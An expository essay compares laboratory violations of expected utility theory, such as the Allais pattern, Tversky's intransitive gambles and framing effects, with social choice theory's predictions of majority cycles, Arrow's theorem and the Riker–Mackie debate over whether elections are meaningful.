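# Individual and Aggregate Rationality in Voting

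## What would make a voter rational, and what would make an electorate rational?

Research on voting draws on two theories of rational choice. The theory of individual choice concerns how one person chooses among options, usually with uncertain results, and its standard version is expected utility theory. Social choice theory covers the procedures, especially elections, that turn many people's preferences into a single decision. Both began as accounts of how a rational chooser or a good procedure would work, and researchers later tested both against what people actually do.

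Individuals are less consistent than the theory of individual choice requires, but electorates, oddly, seem to be more consistent than the theory of collective choice would suggest. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, a Japanese twin study, found that 49% of 1,199 respondents answered a standard pair of questions about gambles in a way that contradicts expected utility theory. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, examined the ballots of twelve presidential elections at the American Psychological Association and found almost no sign of the circular majorities that theorists had warned about.

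The contrast comes mostly from the work of Michel Regenwetter, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his collaborators on behavioural social choice, the research programme that tests the predictions of social choice theory on real ballots and surveys. *Behavioural social choice*, a 2009 status report on the programme by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, separates individual from collective choice, and theories of how people should choose from studies of how they do. For individuals, it describes a long tradition of comparing expected utility theory with observed choices, and a large literature on the biases this revealed. For electorates, it concludes that majority cycles are "surprisingly rare in empirical survey and ballot data".

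The Regenwetter Lab describes the problem of electorate rationality most bluntly on its website. It says that theory gives "bearish" answers about whether a group can reach a consensus at all, yet in real electorates different voting procedures agree remarkably well. It adds, "This contradiction has puzzled researchers for decades." The 2009 review *Perspectives on Preference Aggregation* is more guarded, saying that some researchers had come to think coherent democratic decision making was mathematically impossible and that recent empirical work "qualifies that view".

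The laboratory and ballot findings are not quite comparable. Laboratory studies compare people with a norm, a standard they ought to meet. The ballot studies mostly compare electorates with a forecast, and an electorate can do better than a pessimistic forecast without meeting a high standard. The subjects who choose between gambles are also not the members who fill in the ballots. Whether there is a real puzzle here depends on what "rational" means in each case.

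### One person choosing

Expected utility theory is about lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a job offer from a firm that may go bankrupt.

Suppose Ann can have $36 for certain, or toss a coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays $50 on average. Ann, however, cares less about each extra dollar the more she has, and her utility (a number for how much an outcome is worth to her) happens to be the square root of the money. Nothing is worth 0 to her, $36 is worth 6 and $100 is worth 10. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

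- the sure $36: 1 × 6 = 6
- the toss: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Ann should take the $36. Bob, whose utility is proportional to the money, should toss the coin, because it gives him an expected utility of 50, compared with 36 for taking the $36. Neither is making a mistake, since the theory requires only that each person's choices be consistent, whatever their tastes.

A theory of decisions under risk needs a value and a weight for each outcome, as *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* explains. Expected utility theory uses the probabilities themselves as the weights. Cumulative prospect theory, its best-known rival as a description of real behaviour, overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

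The theory can be stated as a formula or as four axioms about preferences. The formula alone would be hard to test because researchers cannot observe Ann's utilities.

The first is completeness, which means that given any two lotteries, Ann prefers one of them or is indifferent. The second is transitivity, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers A to C. The third, continuity, is more technical. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is as good to her as B. For example, Ann prefers $100 to $36 and $36 to nothing, and a 60% chance of $100 is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her, the same as the sure $36. Continuity rules out, for example, an outcome so bad that she would refuse any chance of it, however small, for any prize.

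The independence axiom does most of the work. A preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Let Ann's choice now come after a preliminary draw that sends her home with nothing four times in five. Her options have become a 20% chance of $36 and a 10% chance of $100, worth 1.2 and 1.0, and she still goes for the $36. The algebra is short. If L is a lottery, N is the third lottery and p is the share of L in the mixture, then

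EU(mixture) = p × EU(L) + (1 − p) × EU(N).

The last term is the same whichever L she picks, so it cannot change her ranking. Someone who takes the sure $36 but prefers the 10% chance of $100 to the 20% chance of $36 violates the axiom, and no choice of utilities can account for both preferences.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is some set of utilities for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is the modern form of a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It makes expected utility theory testable, because an experimenter who finds a subject violating one axiom has refuted the theory for that subject, without knowing anything about what the subject likes.

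### Many people choosing

An electorate has no preferences until somebody picks a rule for extracting them from the ballots, and the choice of rule can matter a great deal. Take seven voters and four candidates:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A | B | D |
| 1 | C | B | A | D |
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |

Plurality, the rule in most British and American elections, elects the candidate with the most first places. Here C wins with three, while A and B have two each.

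A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a two-way majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher who studied such votes in 1785. Here the Condorcet winner is A, who beats B and C by 4 to 3 each and D by 5 to 2.

The Borda count comes from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. It gives a candidate one point for each rival whom a voter ranks lower, and elects the highest total. B gets one point from each of the first two voters, two from the third, two from each of the next pair and three from each of the last pair, which makes 14. A gets 13, C gets 9 and D gets 6, so B wins. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* scores four candidates from 4 down to 1 instead of 3 down to 0. Every candidate then gains one point per ballot and the order stays the same.)

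So three respectable rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. C, the plurality winner, would lose a two-way vote against every rival, including D. The encyclopedia gives a starker example with three candidates, in which the plurality winner gets 34% of first-place votes and the other 66% of voters rank that candidate last.

Under the Borda count, the choice between the two leading candidates can depend on where voters rank a candidate who has no chance of winning. Suppose the last four voters move D, whom nobody ranks first, to the bottom of their ballots and change nothing else. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, but A now has 15 points and B still has 14, so A wins.

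A collective ranking may also not match any voter's own ranking. The Borda order in the original example is B, A, C, D, and no voter submitted that ballot. This is an old observation, and *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* warns researchers that a group's pooled preferences may bear little or no resemblance to those of any member, whatever the method of pooling.

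### The majority cycle

The seven voters at least have a Condorcet winner. Three voters are enough to produce an electorate without one:

- voter 1 ranks A, then B, then C
- voter 2 ranks B, then C, then A
- voter 3 ranks C, then A, then B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a majority cycle, or Condorcet paradox. The majority preference is not transitive, even though every voter's ranking is.

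Plurality and the Borda count both give a three-way tie. Whoever takes office, two voters out of three would rather have had one particular other candidate. If the group votes on two candidates at a time, with the winner going on to meet the third, the order of the votes determines the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C. A chair who knows the ballots can therefore get any result by choosing the order. As Regenwetter and colleagues note in the status report, cycles seem for this reason to cast doubt on the idea of a meaningful majority decision.

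The cycle shows that rational voters do not guarantee a rational electorate, because voters with transitive preferences can form an electorate with intransitive ones. So if electorates turn out to be transitive, the transitivity of their members cannot be the whole explanation.

### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, under some modest-looking conditions, no rule can avoid both the cycle and the Borda count's sensitivity to hopeless candidates. The encyclopedia's statement lists five conditions. The rule must handle every logically possible combination of rankings (universal domain). It must return a complete and transitive ranking (ordering). If every voter prefers B to D, as all seven do above, then the group must too (the weak Pareto principle). The group's order of A and B must depend only on how voters order A and B (independence of irrelevant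 alternatives). Finally, no voter may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. With three or more alternatives and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all five. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering, which it fails because of cycles. The Borda count satisfies ordering but fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the example with D showed. Despite its name, that condition is unrelated to the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

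The theorem concerns what a voting procedure can guarantee. It contains no frequencies, so it cannot be used to predict whether the next election will have a cycle or how often elections will have one. To estimate such frequencies, theorists had to add an assumption about which ballots are likely, most often the impartial culture, under which every ranking is equally likely for each voter. The theorem also does not show that democracy is a sham, although people have read it that way. The political scientist William Riker took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings alone carry too little information for good social decisions. A profile of Regenwetter at the University of Illinois rightly emphasizes the requirement that a procedure have all the desirable properties for "all conceivable preference distributions".

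*Behavioral Social Choice* (Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, 2006) challenges the requirement of universal domain. If democratic decision making need only work for the preferences that real electorates have, then whether majority rule is good enough becomes largely an empirical question, and majority rule remains a strong candidate if actual ballots keep producing transitive majorities. This seems right as far as it goes, but it replaces a guarantee with evidence from past elections, which can't ensure that the next one will also produce a transitive majority. People who write a constitution have to choose the rule before they see the ballots, which is the best reason for wanting universal domain. The theorem holds whatever the data show, but the data can change how much anyone should worry about it.

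### What an electorate could be good at

Transitive majorities are one thing to want from an electorate, and people who praise or disparage voters often have something else in mind.

An electorate is coherent when its majority preferences are transitive and different voting rules give similar results. The three voters in the cycle fail the first condition. The seven voters meet it, since their majorities rank the candidates A, B, D, C, but they fail the second because different voting rules give results that differ about as much as possible. Regenwetter and his collaborators report that electorates are more coherent than theory suggested, on both conditions.

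An electorate or a voter can be coherent and still make terrible decisions. If every voter in a town ranks the unsafe design for a bridge first, that design is the Condorcet, plurality and Borda winner, and the ballots contain no paradox. Likewise, a person can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory and still want foolish things or hold wildly inaccurate beliefs about the odds.

The town fails the test of correctness. An electorate is correct when it picks the option that is better by a standard independent of the vote. In the textbook case of a jury, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jurors decide. With only two verdicts, majorities cannot cycle, and plurality, Borda and pairwise majority always agree, so any jury that avoids a tie is coherent in this sense, even if it convicts an innocent defendant. Conversely, a group whose majorities cycle may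 still elect the best candidate, by luck or by a sensible choice of rule.

Condorcet's jury theorem describes when a majority is likely to be correct. Suppose each juror has the same chance of being right, better than one half but short of certainty, and the jurors err independently. Then the majority of an odd-sized jury of three or more is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. But if each juror is more often wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right shrinks towards zero. Whether a larger group helps therefore depends on how accurate the voters are, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is questionable in many elections because two voters may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much to tax the rich.

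Political scientists have often used a third standard: whether electorates judge governments sensibly, for instance by rewarding and punishing them for things that governments can affect. It is weaker than correctness in one respect, since an analyst can see that voters are responding to something irrelevant without knowing which party would govern better. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate* lists other standards that analysts have tried, which are rational procedure, the voters' own values and interests, and the choices of similar but better-informed voters. The essay argues that what matters is whether whole electorates go wrong, since many individual oddities can disappear in a total of 120 million votes. It still finds "plenty of grounds for pessimism" about voters themselves in half a century of scholarship.

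The puzzle may therefore have a different answer for each standard. The finding that electorates do better than expected concerns coherence, and extending it to the other two standards requires further argument. For example, the ballots of the American Psychological Association can show whether its members' majority preferences formed a cycle, but not whether the members chose the better president or blamed the last one for the right things.

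## How do individuals depart from expected utility theory in the laboratory?

The independence axiom was the first of the four to be seriously challenged. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices between lotteries, and many people's answers to the pair fit no set of utilities. Researchers have tested versions of his pair ever since.

### The Allais pattern

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the version below in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They asked 72 people to imagine each choice. The amounts are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month.

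| Problem | Option | What it pays | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 1 | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| 2 | D | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Either majority choice is fine by itself, but the two do not go together. Set the utility of nothing at 0, which the theory allows, and write u for the utility of a sum of money. Someone who prefers B to A must have

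u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400).

Taking 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500).

But someone who prefers C to D must have

0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400),

which is the same inequality the wrong way round. It makes no difference how much the person likes money or how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

The connection with the independence axiom is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each lottery:

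| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The two problems differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one picks. According to the axiom, they should not affect the choice, but evidently they do. When they pay 2,400, only ticket 34 keeps the riskier option from guaranteeing at least 2,400, and most people will not take that risk for an extra 100. When they pay nothing, the chooser will probably win nothing under either option, so one more losing ticket hardly seems to matter.

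Kahneman and Tversky got a similar result with a pair of problems closer to Ann's choice between $36 and the coin toss. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky cut both chances to a quarter, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. More than half the respondents violated expected utility theory in each of the two pairs.

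### Choosing in circles

The money in these problems was imaginary, which is an obvious complaint. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had avoided it by letting subjects play out one of their chosen gambles as their only payment. His target was transitivity, and he had reason to expect it to hold up, since seven earlier studies that he cited had found no significant violations. He used five gambles:

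| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects saw each gamble's prize as a number, but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore had clearly different prizes, but their chances of winning were almost impossible to tell apart. Tversky guessed that some people would choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the chances looked about the same, and the one with the better chance when the chances clearly differed.

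He called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and it can lead to a cycle. An employer might care most about intelligence but, knowing that IQ tests are unreliable, go by experience when scores differ by three points or less. Yves scores two points higher than Xavier, and Zoe scores two points higher than Yves, but Xavier has the most experience and Zoe the least. The employer therefore prefers Xavier to Yves and Yves to Zoe, but prefers Zoe to Xavier because she scores four points higher.

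In a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky selected the eight who seemed to follow the rule. They mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times. Because people waver, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the subject chose it more than half the time.

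Six of the eight subjects had intransitive preferences by this definition, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five of them. The first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. This one person's choices formed the same kind of cycle that majority voting can produce in a group.

A second experiment gave similar results with college applicants in place of gambles. Thirty-six undergraduates compared applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and Tversky again kept only the students who seemed to follow the rule, of whom there were 15. Their choices were intransitive in 30.7% of all the triples of applicants. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

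Tversky picked subjects who looked intransitive, so his experiments can show that stable cycles are possible but not that they are common, and he claimed only that they are possible. The results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a single session with 36 new students, 13 passed his screening test with the original gambles, but only six did with wider gaps between the chances, and eight with narrower gaps between the prizes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute even the claim that stable cycles are possible, partly because of how Tversky pooled each subject's repeated choices.

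### Prices and wording

People may also rank two gambles one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran three experiments with pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize. Subjects who chose the bet with the better chance often bid more for the other one.

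Suppose Carla chooses the likelier bet over the long shot, but would want at least $3 to sell the likelier bet and at least $5 to sell the long shot. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, the long shot is as good as $5 and the likelier bet is only as good as $3, so she prefers the long shot, which she has just turned down. Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the chance of not winning it, usually by too little, so a large prize raises the price more than it affects a direct choice between bets.

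The theory also assumes that preferences do not depend on how a question is worded. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call this invariance, and their best-known counterexample concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of respondents chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between letting 400 people die for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would, and 78% took the gamble. Both groups faced the same options, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths.

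### Prospect theory in words

With prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky tried to describe choices like these, without justifying them. In this theory, people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, rather than their total wealth or the total number of survivors. The reference point is often whatever they have now, but a change of wording can move it. In the disease problem, "saved" suggests a reference point at which everybody dies, and "die" suggests one at which everybody lives.

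The first units of a gain or a loss count for more than later ones. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which makes saving 200 for certain attractive. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a gamble that might prevent all the deaths seems worth taking. This is why people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. They also mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, which Kahneman and Tversky called loss aversion. For example, many people will refuse a coin toss in which they would either win $110 or lose $100.

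The last part of the theory is that people give too much weight to certainties and to unlikely events, compared with events of middling probability. This explains the Allais pattern, because people give a lot of weight to the 1% chance of nothing in Problem 1 but very little to the difference between 33% and 34% in Problem 2.

### Candidates and policies

Choices about gambles and epidemics are very different from voting. Quattrone and Tversky (1988) came somewhat closer to voting in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, where they asked students at Stanford and Berkeley to choose between political candidates and between options in a referendum.

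In one of Quattrone and Tversky's problems, two economists forecast the standard of living under each of two presidential candidates. The economists nearly agreed about the first candidate but disagreed widely about the second, which made him the riskier choice. Quattrone and Tversky varied how well comparable countries were doing. More respondents chose the riskier candidate when those countries were rich, because the safer candidate's respectable forecasts then looked like falling behind.

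They link this result to incumbency. An incumbent is usually the more predictable candidate, so voters who are content with the status quo should favour incumbents, and voters who feel they are already losing should be more willing to gamble on a challenger. Loss aversion also favours incumbents in normal times, because if a challenger would improve one thing and worsen another by the same amount, voters will give the loss more weight. Both arguments fit the advantage incumbents have, but so do explanations unrelated to risk, such as name recognition and campaign money.

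Another problem involved no uncertainty. Respondents chose between an economic policy with 12% inflation and one with 17% inflation but more people in work. When the question gave unemployment rates of 10% and 5%, 64% chose the high-inflation policy. When it gave the equivalent employment rates of 90% and 95%, only 46% did. Halving unemployment sounds like a much greater achievement than raising employment from 90% to 95%.

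The majority changed sides here, so in a real referendum whoever drafted the question could have decided the result. No test of coherence would have detected this, because a vote between two options passes every such test.

### Wavering

People also often answer differently when they face the same choice a second time. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 attentive participants choose between two small-stakes gambles in each of 47 questions, and answer every question four times. Any two answers from the same participant to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. The economist John Hey had found 89.8% agreement in an earlier experiment with similar gambles, though he compared only consecutive rounds. Spicer and his colleagues suspected that shuffling the questions between rounds caused some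 of the inconsistency, but repeating them in the same order made no difference.

If people answer differently about one time in five when nothing has changed, some apparent violations of expected utility theory must be noise. A person whose preferences satisfy the theory would sometimes choose B and then C by accident.

Noise can't account for the Allais pattern, though. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers B to A also prefers D to C. Suppose people make errors at any rate, but each person chooses the option they prefer at least half the time. For 82% to choose B, at least 64% must prefer it, because even if all of them choose it, at most half of the others will. At least half of that 64%, or 32% of everyone, should then choose D, but only 17% did. Tversky and Kahneman called departures from the theory in general "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

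The participants in the 2024 experiment became more consistent from round to round, especially after the first, but their choices came no closer to maximizing either expected value (the average winnings) or expected utility. Instead, they relied more and more on simple rules of thumb. If they were expected utility maximizers who only needed practice, their choices should have moved closer to the theory as their answers settled down. People can therefore become more likely to give the same answer twice without becoming more consistent with the axioms.

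### Are the violations mistakes?

Leonard Savage, the American statistician who did much to establish expected utility theory as a standard of rationality, at first gave answers to Allais's problem that violated the theory. He then rewrote the problem as a table of tickets, changed one of his answers and concluded that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, the theory could still serve as a standard of rationality even though it doesn't accurately describe how people choose.

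Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with real money in a three-stage experiment. They count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would abandon it after understanding what the axiom and the choices imply.

In the first, subjects said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. These included transitivity, independence and making the same choice whenever the same pair comes up. Another was branch independence, the rule violated in the table of tickets, which says that if two lotteries share a component, replacing it with a different shared component should not change the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the six rules with coloured circles instead of formulas, and subjects who adopted a rule agreed to have it determine their choices. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get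 A rather than C if that rule came up for payment. People generally dislike having choices made for them, so this was a demanding test of whether they wanted the rule.

Subjects adopted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check whether subjects would accept any rule that looked official, the researchers mixed in the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should get C over A. Subjects adopted these opposites only about 10% of the time.

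In the second stage, subjects chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had adopted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. In the third stage, subjects saw each conflict between an axiom they had adopted and their choices, and could change the axiom, the choices, both, or neither. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and changed neither in just over a third.

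So when people revised only one of the two, they kept the axiom more than three times as often as their original choices, which is decent evidence for Savage's view. The inconsistencies that remained are harder to interpret. Perhaps these subjects could not be bothered to revise, or perhaps they regarded the axiom as a good rule with exceptions. In a shorter online experiment on the independence axiom, people with lower scores on a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. One might have expected the reverse if revision came purely from better understanding. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not conclude that violations are mistakes in general.

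People revised their choices even more in a study of retirement investments. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them returned for a second session. The researchers split the independence axiom into six simpler ones to make it easy to see why two choices should match.

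One of the six is about compound lotteries, in which the prize of one lottery is a ticket for another. A 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is a 25% chance of that prize, so people should make the same choice about an investment whether it is presented in one step or two. But 26.1% of the returning students initially chose differently in the two versions. The researchers then put both choices on one screen, asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ, and let students who thought they should match change one, both or neither.

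The returning students started with 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies, compared with the 50% that random choice would give. By the end of the second session, the rate had dropped to 8.4%. Intransitive choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

In any such study, people may change their answers because they think the experimenter wants them to. To check for this, Benjamin and his co-authors also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent, which made up about half the total. Students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so being asked was not enough to make them change. They may still have guessed that a mismatch was the wrong answer, and they lost no money by going along, since the investments were imaginary and they received a flat fee of $40.25 per session. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had money at stake,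 so their results are the better guide to how much people will really revise.

### Violations worth defending

The Cornell students' violations of one of the six simplified axioms did not decline at any stage of either session. The axiom is that the value of an outcome should not depend on what might have happened instead. Benjamin and his co-authors connect it with anticipated regret, which also gives people a reason for the Allais pattern. Someone who takes A and gets nothing has given up a certain 2,400, whereas someone who takes C and gets nothing knows that D would probably have paid nothing too. It does not seem foolish to want to avoid the first experience more than the second.

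A defender of expected utility theory can reply that "nothing, after turning down a certain 2,400" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". With the outcomes relabelled, the pattern no longer violates the axiom. But if any feeling can go into the description of an outcome, it's hard to see what choice could count as a violation.

None of Tversky's subjects who compared college applicants had noticed that their preferences were intransitive. One, on seeing the evidence, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that produced the cycle, the same person called it "a reasonable way to make choices". Ignoring small differences saves effort, which may justify an occasional cycle.

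The most ambitious defence is that even someone who thinks carefully and feels no regret need not satisfy the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. The theory attributes all caution to the shape of a person's utilities, as with Ann, who values each extra dollar less than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities, and may give extra weight to the worst ones.

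Her approach starts with what a lottery guarantees and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. Option A guarantees nothing, gives a 99% chance of at least 2,400 and a 33% chance of a further 100. If the weights equal the chances, the result is ordinary expected utility. Suppose that a cautious person, whose utility is proportional to money, raises each chance to the power 1.25, which makes it smaller:

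- A: 0.99^1.25 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.25 × 100 ≈ 2,395
- B: 2,400
- C: 0.33^1.25 × 2,500 ≈ 625
- D: 0.34^1.25 × 2,400 ≈ 623

This person applies the same attitude to risk in both problems and so chooses B and C, the choices most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents made.

The usual objection to violating the independence axiom is that it leads people to change their plans halfway through for no good reason. Suppose Dora prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of 3,000 and pays a little to exchange it for one with a 20% chance of 4,000. The draw has two steps, and the first has a 75% chance of eliminating both kinds of ticket. If Dora gets through, her ticket has an 80% chance of winning 4,000, and she pays again to exchange it for a certain 3,000. She has now paid twice for what her first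 ticket would have given her. Defenders of such preferences reply that a sensible person would foresee the second exchange and either refuse the first or stick to the plan.

Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 people a two-step version of this choice, which they had to make before the first step. The overall chances were still 25% and 20%, but 78% of people now chose the 3,000, compared with 35% when the question gave the overall chances directly. Someone with a settled attitude to risk of the kind Buchak defends would choose the same way both times, so not everything people do with these lotteries is rational on her theory.

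## Why did theorists expect elections to be incoherent?

Theorists' low expectations of electorates came mainly from the impartial culture, the assumption that every ranking is equally likely for each voter.

### Voters as dice

In an impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three candidates, independently of the other voters.

The ballot ABC ranks A first, B second and C third. Three voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs at least two votes for each of these three results, or six in all. No voter can supply more than two, because anyone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. So every voter must supply exactly two, and each must leave out a different one. This happens only if one voter has ABC, another BCA and another CAB, and there are six ways to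 assign these ballots to the three voters. The reverse cycle can occur in six more ways, so if all 216 combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

The chance that there is no Condorcet winner grows with the number of voters, and faster with the number of candidates. The table gives this chance, using figures collected in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020).

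| Candidates | 3 voters | Very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

If each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking of the candidates, then with ten candidates and a very large electorate, there is a 48.9% chance that no candidate beats every other one head-to-head. With more than three candidates, the chance of a cycle somewhere is higher still, because even when one candidate beats all the others, the others may form a cycle among themselves.

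One might have guessed 25% for three candidates. Each of the three majorities can go either way, which makes eight patterns, and two of them are cycles. But the majorities are not separate coin tosses. A voter who ranks A over B also ranks A over C two times out of three, so if A beats B, A will probably beat C as well. The correlation is 1/3, and the chance of a cycle in a very large electorate is

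1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

Theorists were pessimistic because the probability of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of candidates grows very large, even though it is only one in eleven for three candidates. More voters also seemed to make cycles more likely, and Regenwetter and colleagues report in *Behavioral Social Choice* that people commonly claimed low turnout was desirable under majority rule for this reason.

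### From cycles to meaningless elections

Riker made the fullest case against majority decisions in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) breaks it into five steps. Majorities can cycle. When they do, the result may depend on the order of the votes, and therefore on whoever controls the agenda. Voters can also misreport their preferences to get a better result, which makes the outcome arbitrary and hides what they really want. Different voting rules may pick different winners from the same rankings. Supposedly, then, nobody can infer voters' preferences from an election result, and even if a result did reflect them fairly, nobody could know that it did. In Riker's view, voters must still be able to remove officials, because this protects liberty, but there is nothing correct about their decision to do so.

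Mackie, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, rejects every step of this argument. He argues that cycles are absent or trivial among mass electorates and that nobody has demonstrated a damaging one in a real legislature. Control of the agenda therefore matters little, and equal access to it would solve any remaining problem. He also argues that strategic voting tends to keep results near the centre of opinion, and that the common voting rules mostly agree on real preferences, though they disagree in contrived examples. Because preferences are hidden, a manipulation might go unnoticed in any one election, but in his view it doesn't follow that manipulations could go unnoticed across all elections.

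Mackie's point about manipulation is a matter of logic, but his other replies are largely claims about how voters and legislators behave, so they depend on evidence. This concedes less to Riker than it might seem to, because Riker needs evidence too. The possibility of a cycle does not make an election meaningless if no cycle occurs in it.

Some of Riker's opponents accepted that majorities cycle but saw benefits in it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that a society with many cross-cutting divisions resembles an impartial culture, so its majorities will often cycle. He thought this was good for stability, since the losers on an issue can hope to win on it later. Mackie replies that two of Miller's claims conflict. If cycles allow any minority to win, they also allow extreme policies that most people oppose, which would cause more resentment than hope. But if strategic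 voting keeps results near the centre, as Miller also suggested, extreme minorities will hardly ever win. Mackie also doubts that even a diverse society comes close to an impartial culture. People live in the same world and want many of the same things, such as peace and prosperity, so their rankings will be correlated.

### One electorate, several winners

Riker's step about rival voting rules has more behind it than a few odd examples. Take nine voters:

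- four rank ABC
- three rank CBA
- two rank BCA

Plurality puts A first with four votes, then C with three and B with two. But in head-to-head votes, B beats C by 6 to 3 and A by 5 to 4, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majority order is B, C, A, the reverse of the plurality order.

According to a status report by Regenwetter and colleagues, the mathematician Donald Saari devised an algorithm for constructing electorates that produce virtually any combination of differences between voting methods.

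Like Arrow's theorem, this result is about what is possible. To estimate how often voting rules disagree, researchers mostly went back to the impartial culture and related models. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated a version with five candidates in which voters could be indifferent between some of them. The Condorcet, Borda and plurality winners were the same candidate only 46% of the time.

### Preferences that cannot cycle

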